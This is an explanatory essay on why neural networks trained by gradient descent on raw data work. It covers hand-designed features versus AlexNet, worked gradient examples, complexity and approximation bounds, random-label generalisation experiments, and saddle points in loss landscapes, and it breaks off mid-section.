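# Why Gradient Descent on Raw Data Learns Predictive Models Without Hand-Designed Features, and Why the Reason Is Still Unclear

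## What is learned from raw data, and what did people design by hand before?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes a prediction, such as the name of the object in the photograph. The parameters are set by a procedure called gradient descent, not by hand. It starts from random values and repeatedly changes them slightly to improve the predictions on a collection of examples. Since the early 2010s, this method has replaced most older ones in image recognition, speech recognition and language processing, and today's large language models are also trained this way. It is still partly unclear why it works so well.

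In older methods, an expert wrote a program that computed features, quantities that make the prediction easier than the raw input does, and only a simple classifier at the end learned from examples. A well-known example is SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which picks out distinctive points in an image and describes the neighbourhood of each. Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, designed it to give the same output when a picture is enlarged or rotated, and nearly the same output when the light or the viewpoint changes. *Image Matching* (Girod, 2013) sets out the steps for describing each point. The program finds the main direction in which brightness changes around the point and rotates its coordinates to match. It measures the change in brightness at 16 × 16 positions, groups these into 4 × 4 blocks, and adds up for each block how much of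 the change runs in each of eight directions. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers per point, computed by the same procedure for every image.

People arrived at such recipes through much trial and error. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), which introduced HOG, a related set of features for detecting pedestrians, varied each stage of the computation and measured the effect. Fine divisions of direction, coarse divisions of space and careful correction for local contrast all helped. This was a form of optimisation in which a researcher chose among a handful of settings.

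Both approaches competed in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Entries were scored by top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. The University of Oxford's entry was typical of the field. It computed SIFT features and colour statistics across each image, condensed them into one very long list of numbers, and trained a linear classifier (a weighted sum for each category) on that list. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) won with a neural network, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on the raw red, green and blue pixel values, after cropping the images to one size and subtracting the average.

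The winner's top-5 error was 15.3% and the runner-up's was 26.2%. This gap slightly overstates the network's advantage, because the 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which were trained on extra images. The official ImageNet results also list a 16.4% entry that used only the supplied data. Comparing that entry with the runner-up is fairer, since both combined several classifiers. (A single network got 18.2%.) The best entries from the three leading teams with hand-designed features were within one percentage point of each other, and the network was about ten points ahead of all of them.

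The network's first layer learned to respond to edges at particular orientations and to blobs of colour, although nobody had specified what it should measure. SIFT, which was designed by hand, also starts from oriented changes in brightness. But in the network, all the later steps were learned too, in a single process from the pixels to the label, called end-to-end training.

### One step of gradient descent

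Bach (2025), in *Optimization in Machine Learning*, writes both approaches in the same notation, with input x, parameters w and prediction h(x). With hand-designed features, h(x) = w · Φ(x), where Φ is the fixed program that computes the features and w holds the weights of the final sum. A neural network stacks layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, often max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layers before the last one compute the features, so the features change as w changes.

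Training needs a number that measures how badly the outputs miss the targets. This is the loss, usually an average over the training examples. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up and the others stayed put. Gradient descent, which Bach traces to Cauchy in 1847, moves every parameter against its slope:

new w = old w − (step size) × (gradient of the loss at old w)

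The step size is also called the learning rate. A network with two parameters is enough to illustrate all of this. Suppose it predicts h(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x) and has one training example, with input x = 2 and target 3. The parameters start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5.

The hidden value is max(0, 2) = 2 and the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The squared-error loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slopes are calculated backwards, starting with the slope of the loss with respect to the output, which is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. The output is w₂ times the hidden value, so the slope for w₂ is −4 × 2 = −8. The slope for the hidden value is −4 × 0.5 = −2, and since the hidden value is w₁ times 2 here, the slope for w₁ is −2 × 2 = −4. Both parameters have negative slopes, so gradient descent increases both. With a step size of 0.05, w₁ becomes 1.2 and w₂ becomes 0.9. The output is now 2.16 and the loss has fallen from 4 to about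 0.71.

(A step ten times as long would have been a disaster: w₁ = 3, w₂ = 4.5, an output of 27 and a loss of 576.)

Backpropagation computes the slopes by working backwards from the output, using each slope to get the ones before it. It applies the chain rule of calculus in an order that avoids repeating calculations. This matters because one backward pass gives the slopes for all the parameters, and the 2012 network had 60 million of them.

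Computing the gradient over all 1.2 million images for every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which goes back to Robbins and Monro in 1951, estimates the gradient from a small random batch and takes a step after each batch. Krizhevsky and colleagues used batches of 128 images and went through the training set roughly 90 times, taking more than 800,000 steps in five or six days on two graphics processors.

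Training error is the network's error on the examples used to set its parameters. Test error is its error on new examples from the same source, and is the one people care about. The little network shows that the two can differ greatly. Suppose the target is always 1.5 times the input. Training ends with w₁ × w₂ = 1.5, which fits the example x = 2 perfectly. But for x = −2, the network outputs 0 when the right answer is −3.

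When people fixed the features and trained only the final classifier, a standard loss was convex (roughly bowl-shaped), so gradient descent with suitable step sizes led to the lowest possible loss. End-to-end training doesn't have that guarantee. If the small network starts at w₁ = −1 instead of 1, the hidden value and both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights and the loss stays at 9.

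### What people still design

Deep learning still involves human design. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a deep learning system down into an architecture, a dataset, a task (the loss) and a learning rule with its starting values, all of which people choose.

Architecture is the clearest case. The first five layers of the 2012 network were convolutional, which means that each unit takes input from a small window of the layer below, and units at different positions share the same weights. The first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, or about 35,000 weights. Without sharing, it would need about 105 million, more than the whole network had. Sharing helps only if a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is also worth detecting in the others. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that convolutional networks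 make "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images".

They also made many smaller choices. Some were forms of data augmentation, which trains the network to give the same label to altered copies of a photograph, such as a cat in dimmer light. They used random crops and mirror images, which multiplied the training set by 2,048 (though the copies overlapped heavily), and they reported substantial overfitting without them. Random changes of colour and brightness cut the top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, by over one percentage point. A normalisation step, which scaled each unit's activity by that of its neighbours, cut the top-1 error by 1.4 points. They drew the initial weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, gave some units a positive initial offset to help learning start, and lowered the learning rate by hand whenever progress stalled.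 Other people had already collected the photographs from the web and paid workers to label them.

Later systems added tokenisation. The transformer, an architecture from language processing, takes in a sequence of pieces called tokens. For text, these are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, so even "raw text" is split before it reaches the network. For images, the Vision Transformer splits the picture into a grid of square patches and can combine information from any of the patches from the first layer on. It has far fewer built-in assumptions about which pixels belong together than a convolutional network.

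Comparing the Vision Transformer with convolutional networks is a useful test of how much built-in structure helps. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs* (2025) notes that convolutional networks do better when training data are limited, and attributes this to locality and weight sharing. The transformer did better in early tests with a great deal of data. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, found that it needed two to four times less computation to reach the same accuracy as ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks.

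But the ResNets were an old design by then. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that an updated convolutional network matched or outperformed Swin Transformers of similar size, including after training on a larger dataset. (Swin Transformers restrict attention to local windows, so they resemble convolutional networks more than standard Vision Transformers do.) In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues went larger, training convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images and fine-tuning them on ImageNet. They reached 90.3% top-1 accuracy using about 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. Published Vision Transformers had reached 90.2%, 90.3% and 90.45%, which Smith and colleagues estimate took 120,000, 130,000 and 280,000 core hours respectively. The comparison is not exact, because the transformers had trained on a slightly smaller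 version of the dataset and the convolutional networks suited that particular chip. But the results are close enough to make a large advantage for either design unlikely.

These comparisons rule out convolution specifically as the explanation for learning from pixels, but they don't show that architecture is unimportant. Smith and colleagues conclude that data and computation matter most for a "sensibly designed" model, by which they mean one that is expressive enough and that gradients can pass through stably. Researchers took decades to learn how to meet those conditions. Simon and colleagues instead read the comparisons as a sign that the two architectures share similar inductive biases (leanings towards some solutions over others). The accuracies alone don't show whether the bias hardly matters at this scale or both architectures have the bias that matters. They may share one such bias,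 since a transformer applies the same weights to every patch, much as a convolution applies the same filter across an image.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers made short-term gains by building in their own knowledge of the problem, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. He wrote that computer vision had discarded edges and SIFT features and kept only convolution and certain invariances.

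Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied within days that the human knowledge had merely moved into the architecture, the training regime and the labelled data. He is right, but the knowledge also became less specific, because SIFT specifies what to measure, while convolution specifies only that the same measurements should be made everywhere. He also expected that making a network learn translation invariance (that an object may appear anywhere in the frame) would increase the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. But the Vision Transformer has less of this built in, and at scale it needs about as much computation as convolutional networks.

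Sutton's lesson holds up well as a summary of history. He argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it pull ahead. This doesn't explain why neural networks trained by gradient descent turn extra computation into better predictions on new inputs. A lookup table of labelled photographs can also absorb any amount of data and storage, but it will not recognise a photograph it has never stored. The networks of the 1980s already used backpropagation, and Krizhevsky and colleagues say in a later prologue to their paper that what had been missing was labelled data and computing power. That explains when the method started to work, but not why it works.

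### Four puzzles

"Why does it work?" is really four questions, and the two-parameter network can fail at each of them separately.

Representation is the question of whether a network of practical size has any parameter setting that gives the right answer. The little network has none for the rule "1.5 times the input", because it outputs zero on one side of zero whatever its weights are. With a second hidden unit, it can compute the rule exactly as 1.5 · max(0, x) − 1.5 · max(0, −x).

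The optimisation question is why small downhill steps find a good setting of the weights, given that one exists. In the example with x = 2, steps that start from w₁ = −1 don't find one, even though infinitely many settings fit perfectly. Real networks start with millions of random weights, and their loss isn't bowl-shaped either, yet they usually reach a good fit.

The question of feature formation is how the inner layers come to compute something useful. This is separate from optimisation, because a good fit does not show that any feature has formed. For example, if w₁ is fixed at 1 and only w₂ is trained, the loss still goes to zero, but the hidden value does not change. In large networks the features often do change, and separately trained networks often end up with similar ones. A theory of low training loss would not by itself predict this.

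The question of generalisation is why a network that fits its training data also predicts well on new data. If the network with two hidden units, the second of which responds only to negative inputs, is trained only on x = 2, the slope of the loss with respect to the second unit's weights is zero at every step, so those weights keep their random starting values. The training loss reaches zero, but the prediction for x = −2 still depends on those random values.

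Most of the confusion in discussions of deep learning comes from treating an answer about representation, optimisation or generalisation as an answer about another of the three. There is a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, which answers one version of the representation question but doesn't show that gradient descent will find the approximation. For some networks, gradient descent has been proved to drive the training loss to zero. Such a proof can't establish that the networks will generalise, because large networks can also be trained to fit randomly assigned labels, where there is nothing to generalise.

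## Why did established theory suggest that this should fail?

Theorists had studied neural networks for decades before 2012, and much of what they had proved was discouraging. They had reason to expect that training would take too long, that a network would need too many parameters, and that a network large enough to fit the data would predict badly. The main theorems are correct, so the networks that succeed in practice must not meet all of their assumptions.

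### Training a tiny network can be intractable

In the late 1980s, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied one of the smallest networks with a hidden layer. Two hidden units each read all n inputs, which are 0 or 1, and one output unit reads the two hidden units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and gives one of two outputs, depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide, for a given list of examples, whether any weights make the network get all of them right.

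A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow calls this the biggest open problem in mathematics.

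The proof disguises a known hard puzzle as a training set. In the puzzle, you have some items and a list of groups of those items, and you must divide the items into two parts so that no group lies entirely within one part. Each item becomes an input with a single 1, labelled minus. Each group becomes an input with a 1 for every member, labelled plus, and so does the all-zero input. A hidden unit makes a flat cut through the space of inputs, and the two cuts together have to separate the minuses from the pluses. The items that the first cut separates from the all-zero point form one part, and the second cut gives the other. If a whole group lay in one part, the same cut would also catch the group's own point, which is the sum of its members' points, and a plus would end up among the minuses. So the right weights exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (Six extra examples rule out other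 ways of using the two cuts.)

This is a worst-case result. If P and NP differ, every fast training method fails on some training sets, but the only such sets the proof provides are built from puzzles. The result also assumes that the network is fixed in advance and requires a perfect fit.

Blum and Rivest noticed that changing the network might make a hard training problem easy, and they gave an example. Training a variant of their network, with an exclusive-or at the output and inputs that can take three values, is also NP-complete. But a single threshold unit that receives the inputs and the product of every pair of them can classify anything this variant can, and training it takes only polynomial time. The single unit is easier to train even though it is larger, with on the order of n² weights compared with about 2n in the variant.

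Threshold units have no useful slopes, so gradient descent can't train them. The units people use today are also hard to train in the worst case. One common kind is the ReLU, which computes max(0, u). *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding the least squared error is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) even for a single ReLU. If some setting of the weights fits perfectly, one ReLU becomes easy to train, but two or more remain NP-hard. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) shows that training remains NP-hard even when the number of inputs is fixed. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (Boob, 2018) shows that training a network with two hidden layers is NP-hard, but that a polynomial-time method exists if the first hidden layer has enough surplus units.

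Some of this work also estimated how long training must take. NP-hardness alone can't provide such estimates, so they relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-variable clauses. ETH was the conjecture that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026, each with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's algorithm appears in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

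The following bounds have therefore lost their support:

- Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality*, had argued from ETH that brute force, which takes time n^O(d) for n examples with d inputs, is essentially the best way to train a single ReLU.
- Goel and colleagues had a bound exponential in 1/e for training two or more ReLUs to within an error e. They assumed Gap-ETH, which implies ETH and so falls with it.
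- Their bound for one ReLU, exponential in 1/e², assumed a new hypothesis about finding dense parts of sparse graphs. That falls too, because one can write the graph problem as a 3-SAT formula with a number of variables proportional to the number of vertices.

The bounds may still be true, as Fortnow points out about ETH's consequences in general in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The NP-completeness and NP-hardness proofs still hold because they never used ETH. The new algorithms also won't make training faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any formula that fits in a computer.

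### The curse of dimensionality

Even if training were free, the network would need enough parameters to represent the answer. In 1989 DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved a lower bound on that number. Take all functions of d inputs, each input between 0 and 1, whose derivatives up to order r stay below a fixed size. The number r is the target smoothness. Any scheme that can approximate every one of these functions to within an error e, and whose parameters vary continuously with the function, needs at least about

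e^(−d/r) parameters,

up to a constant factor that depends on d and r.

The formula comes from counting the cells in a grid. With r = 1, only the slope is bounded, so the function can change by about 0.1 over a distance of 0.1. Determining it to that accuracy requires dividing each input's range into ten pieces. This makes 10^d cells, and the function can rise or dip in each one almost independently of its neighbors. With more bounded derivatives, a short polynomial can describe the function across a wider cell. The polynomial's error in a cell of width h is about h^r, so h can be as large as e^(1/r), and the number of cells falls to e^(−d/r).

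Take e = 0.1 and d = 1000, roughly the number of pixels in a 32 × 32 greyscale picture. The bound gives 10^1000 parameters for r = 1 and 10^500 for r = 2. A million (10^6) parameters suffice only if 1000/r is at most about 6, so r must be at least about 167. It is hard to see why the function from pixels to "cat" should have 167 well-behaved derivatives. The photographs in the 2012 contest had far more than 1,000 pixels, so r would have to be even larger for them.

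The continuity condition is a real restriction, since nothing obliges training to choose similar weights for similar targets. Yarotsky showed in 2018 that very deep ReLU networks can do better without it. But for r = 1 the improvement only halves the exponent, and 10^500 is no more practical than 10^1000. What really limits the theorem is the word "every". It gives the cost of being ready for any function in the class, and a particular function may be much cheaper. (The sum of the 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 weights, all equal to 1.)

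The universal approximation theorems don't overcome the dimension bound, although people sometimes cite them against it. Cybenko, and separately Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, proved, also in 1989, that some network with one hidden layer can approximate any given continuous function on a bounded region to within any chosen positive error. The theorems don't limit the number of units in that layer, so they are consistent with the bound of DeVore and colleagues even if the network needs 10^1000 units. A lookup table with small enough cells is also a universal approximator.

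### The same network can learn or memorise

Large networks raised the opposite worry, that a model flexible enough to fit anything would also fit the accidents of its training data and so do badly on new data. Statistical learning theory formalizes this flexibility as capacity, a measure of how freely a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. The best-known measure is the VC dimension, which for two labels is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

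The central theorem is that if a class of functions has finite capacity and there are enough examples, then with high probability the training error and the test error are close for every function in the class at once. This holds for any source of examples, as long as each example is drawn independently from that source. The bound on the gap between the two errors grows with the capacity of the class. So on the classical account, a model predicts well because it fits the training data and belongs to a class with low capacity.

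Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this account could apply to real networks. They trained standard networks on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten categories, and on the ImageNet photographs from the 2012 contest. They then repeated the training with every label replaced by a random one, keeping the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. The table gives the percentage of images the networks classified correctly when trained without penalties on the weights, data augmentation or other explicit regularisation.

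| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional), CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional), CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet (top-1) | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

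Networks trained on random labels did no better on test images than guessing, which scores 10% on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. But they fitted the training set almost as well as networks trained on the true labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Convolutional networks also reached a perfect fit when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise. Explicit regularisation made less difference than one might expect. A penalty on large weights stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels, but not Inception or the fully connected networks.

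The small Inception network shows why capacity alone can't explain the difference. Its training and test accuracies are 90 percentage points apart on random labels and 14 points apart on true labels. A bound on this gap that uses only capacity and the number of examples is the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the labels. It must be at least 90 points to hold for random labels. For true labels, it therefore guarantees a test accuracy of only about 10%, which is no better than guessing, while the network scored 85.75%.

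Another measure, Rademacher complexity, fails even more directly. For two labels, +1 and −1, it is how well, on average, the best function in the class matches random labels. A class that can match every possible labeling has the maximum complexity, 1.

Counting only the functions that SGD reaches in practice, which may be a small part of what the architecture can express, doesn't solve the problem with capacity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that SGD also reached the functions that fit random labels. Counting parameters doesn't solve it either. The fully connected network has 1.74 million parameters and the small Inception network has 1.65 million, but their test accuracies on true labels differ by 33 percentage points.

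Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct examples with d inputs. For the cropped CIFAR10 images they used, this comes to 102,352 weights. The construction orders the examples along one direction and gives each its own hidden unit, which is zero for all earlier examples. One can then set the output weights one at a time, each fitting the next example without changing the outputs for earlier ones. This takes very little computation, so a perfect fit isn't hard to find once the network has a hidden unit per example. The NP-hardness results are about networks with far fewer units.

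The capacity theorem is still true. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, its guarantee has to hold for every possible source of examples, and a class with too much capacity loses the guarantee. It doesn't follow that such a class will do badly on a particular source. (Newer bounds that also use the labels or the trained weights can give different figures for the two runs, so they escape this argument.)

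### No free lunch

According to Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem, every learning algorithm has the same average accuracy on inputs outside its training set if all possible labellings of a finite set of inputs are weighted equally. With two labels, that average is 50%.

For example, suppose an algorithm has to label the eight possible three-bit inputs with 0 or 1, and has seen the correct labels of six. The labels of the other two could be 00, 01, 10 or 11, all of which are consistent with what it has seen. If it predicts 00, it gets two, one, one and none right in these four cases, an average of one out of two. Any other prediction has the same average. So, averaged over all possible labelings, gradient descent does no better on unseen inputs than a method that picks the rule that did worst on the training data.

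The theorem is limited because it weights all possible labellings equally. A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels can take 2^784 forms, about 10^236, so there are 2^(2^784) ways to sort such images into two categories. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has at most 2^32,000,000 settings. Wolpert's average therefore consists almost entirely of labellings that the network couldn't represent even with perfect training. In a typical labelling, changing a single pixel has an even chance of changing the label. Zhang and colleagues' random labels were of this kind, and their networks did no better than chance on new images, as one would expect from the theorem.

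Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude from such theorems that every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias. Gradient descent on a neural network must have one, and that bias must suit photographs and sentences much better than it suits an average labelling.

### Arbitrary targets and arbitrary data

Blum and Rivest's theorem allows any training set, and DeVore and colleagues' allows any function with r bounded derivatives. The capacity guarantee has to cover any source of examples, and Wolpert's average includes every labelling. None of these results assumes anything specific about images, speech or text. If networks succeed where the results give no reason to expect it, their success must depend on something the results leave out.

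Networks may fit their training data for one reason and predict well on new images for another. They fit random labels, and even random noise, with little extra training, so the regularity of natural data can't be the main reason why fitting is easy. Network size is a better candidate, because using a larger network has often made a hard training problem easy. Accurate prediction on new images disappears when the labels are random, so it requires some regularity in the labels, and the dimension bound suggests that a few bounded derivatives are not enough. Zhang and colleagues likewise concluded that the reason optimisation is easy in practice differs from the reason networks generalise.

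Some of the pessimism is justified, because gradient descent can fail badly even on simple targets such as parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones). In other cases, gradient descent works without a theoretical guarantee, as when people use step sizes that violate the usual curvature bound, a limit on how fast the gradient may change. Simon and colleagues see the field moving from rigorous worst-case bounds to accurate predictions of average behaviour. But predicting an average requires a distribution of data, and nobody knows how to write down the distribution of photographs.

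## Why does training not get stuck in bad local minima?

Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at its current position, so it could get stuck in a local minimum where the loss is far above its lowest value. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) recall that the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s often trained unreliably, which helped drive researchers towards methods with convex losses. People who worked with larger networks found that runs started from different random weights ended at different weights but reached nearly the same accuracy.

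Bad local minima exist. The two-parameter network h(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x) has a region of them, since its loss on the training example is 9 wherever w₁ is negative. We need to explain why large networks seldom end up at such minima, or why it does so little harm when they do.

### Minima and saddles

At a critical point all the slopes are zero, so gradient descent that starts there doesn't move. The second derivatives usually show what kind of point it is. They form a matrix, the Hessian, whose eigenvalues measure how the loss curves along a set of perpendicular directions. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If all are negative, it is a local maximum. If both signs occur, it is a saddle, where the loss rises along some directions and falls along others. If some eigenvalues are zero and the rest have one sign, the second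 derivatives aren't enough to determine the type of point.

Taking the max out of the little network gives h(x) = w₂w₁x. With the same training example (input 2, target 3), the loss is (2w₁w₂ − 3)². Both slopes are zero at w₁ = w₂ = 0, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues 12 and −12. The loss falls if the two weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move away with opposite signs, so the point is a saddle. The minima are the points on the two curves where w₁w₂ = 1.5, and the loss is zero at all of them.

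### The argument from high dimension

*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin et al., 2014) argued that the obstacles in large networks are mostly saddle points. A crude version of the argument treats the sign of each Hessian eigenvalue at a critical point as an independent coin toss. The point is a minimum if every eigenvalue is positive, which has a probability of 1/4 with two parameters and 2^−100, or about 10^−30, with 100.

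The crude version of the argument implies that there are hardly any minima at all, good or bad. Dauphin and colleagues relied on a better version from statistical physics, Bray and Dean's 2007 analysis of smooth functions drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. The eigenvalues at a critical point of such a function are spread around a centre, and the whole spread shifts towards positive values at lower critical points. Many eigenvalues are negative at high points, and all are positive near the global minimum. A critical point far above the global minimum is therefore almost certainly a saddle, and nearly all local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible.

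Dauphin and colleagues tested whether the prediction for random functions also holds for small neural networks with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken versions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They found critical points with Newton's method, which divides each part of the step by the corresponding eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue reverses that part of the step, so the method moves towards saddles as well as minima. As predicted, more of the eigenvalues were negative at critical points with higher loss. Many eigenvalues were also close to zero, so the saddles sit on wide plateaus where gradient descent is slow. These results support the general picture, but only for small networks and the critical points that Newton's method reached.

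Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the picture from the network itself. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. A path whose units are all active contributes its input value multiplied by all the weights along it. To make the sum tractable, they assumed that every path has its own independent random input, although in a real network a huge number of paths start from the same pixel. They assumed that each path is active with the same probability, whatever the input. They also assumed that many weights are redundant, that every combination of the distinct weights occurs about equally often, and that the sum of the squares of these weights is constant.

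With these assumptions, the loss has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý had already worked out where the critical points of that energy lie. In a very large system, all the minima lie in a band just above the global minimum, and so do the saddles with only a few downward directions. The critical points above the band are saddles with many downward directions.

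Choromanska and colleagues compared this with experiments. They trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. Test loss varied widely among the small networks but little among the large ones. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 at 25 units to 0.41 at 500, so searching for the lowest training loss would do little to reduce test loss. They conjectured, but did not prove, that SGD always ends in the band.

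Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, points out that the assumptions remove the labels from the simplified loss, so its value doesn't depend on what the network is supposed to learn. They also remove the nonlinearity of the units. The agreement with the experiments is loose, and other causes could produce it. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the calculation beyond ReLUs and found both strengths and weaknesses in the spin-glass model. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has stopped trying to derive an explicit link and instead uses spin-glass-like functions to study gradient descent in many dimensions.

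### Escaping from saddles

If most critical points are saddles, it matters whether gradient descent escapes them. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) discusses the function f(x, y) = ½x² − ½y² + ¼y⁴, which has a saddle at the origin and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Near the origin, a step of size 0.1 multiplies x by 0.9 and y by about 1.1. Because y grows in magnitude, the descent leaves the saddle unless y starts at exactly zero. The starting points with y = 0 form a line, which has no area, so a random start has zero probability of lying on it.

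Lee and colleagues proved that this holds generally for strict saddles, where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. The function must have continuous second derivatives, and its gradient must change no faster than some rate L, the curvature bound. Gradient descent with a fixed step size below 1/L then has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle from a random start. Their proof could rule out all the strict saddles at once only if the saddles were countable. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) removed this restriction, which matters for networks because their critical points often form continuous curves. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) allows larger steps under an extra condition on the Hessian.

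Even when gradient descent is certain to leave a saddle point, it can take a very long time to do so. In the example, y takes about 49 steps to grow from 0.001 to 0.1, and about 121 steps if it starts at 0.000001. One such delay is harmless, but *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs fairly natural functions with a series of saddles. Plain gradient descent takes several times longer to pass each saddle than the one before, so the total time grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

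Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, showed that gradient descent can escape saddle points with little extra computation. When the slopes become very small, their method moves the parameters a tiny distance in a random direction and then resumes descent. The points from which descent would stay near the saddle form a thin band, so the random move almost always lands outside it. The number of steps grows with the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of parameters. An earlier guarantee for noisy gradient descent grew at least with the fourth power of the number of parameters itself. For 60 million parameters, these factors are about 10^5 and 10^31.

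SGD's random batches already add some noise, but Lee and colleagues caution that guarantees of this kind need noise in every direction, which batches often don't provide. The theorems also don't apply directly to ReLU networks, because their slopes jump wherever a unit switches on, so the curvature bound fails there. And the theorems guarantee only that training reaches a local minimum, which helps only if that minimum is a good one.

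### Linear networks and small ReLU networks

Theorists best understand deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them. The layers multiply out to a single matrix, so the network can compute only linear functions. Its loss, for example (2w₁w₂ − 3)², is still non-convex in the weights.

Kawaguchi proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of a deep linear network with squared error is a global minimum, and every other critical point is a saddle. This holds for any depth and any layer widths. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) proves that every local minimum is also global for any convex differentiable loss, if the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input or the output. If the loss is not differentiable, there can be local minima that are not global.

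Depth can slow descent even in this little network. With three weights in a row, the loss is (2w₁w₂w₃ − 3)², and all its second derivatives are zero at the origin. The loss falls if all three weights grow together, so the origin is a saddle, but it has no negative eigenvalue, so Lee and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it. Descent nearby is very slow because the slopes are tiny. If each weight is 0.01, each slope is only −0.0012. Kawaguchi showed that saddles without negative eigenvalues occur in all linear networks with two or more hidden layers, and never in those with one.

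He also extended the result to ReLU networks, but he had to keep the assumption that a path's activity doesn't depend on the input, even though that dependence is what makes a ReLU network nonlinear.

The result is false without the assumption. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies networks that add up the outputs of their ReLUs. A student network with n ReLUs had to match the outputs of a fixed teacher network with k ReLUs. The teacher's weight vectors were perpendicular to each other and had length 1. The inputs came from a normal distribution, and the loss was the exact average over all possible inputs, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. A student with n = k can reach zero loss by having the same weights as the teacher.

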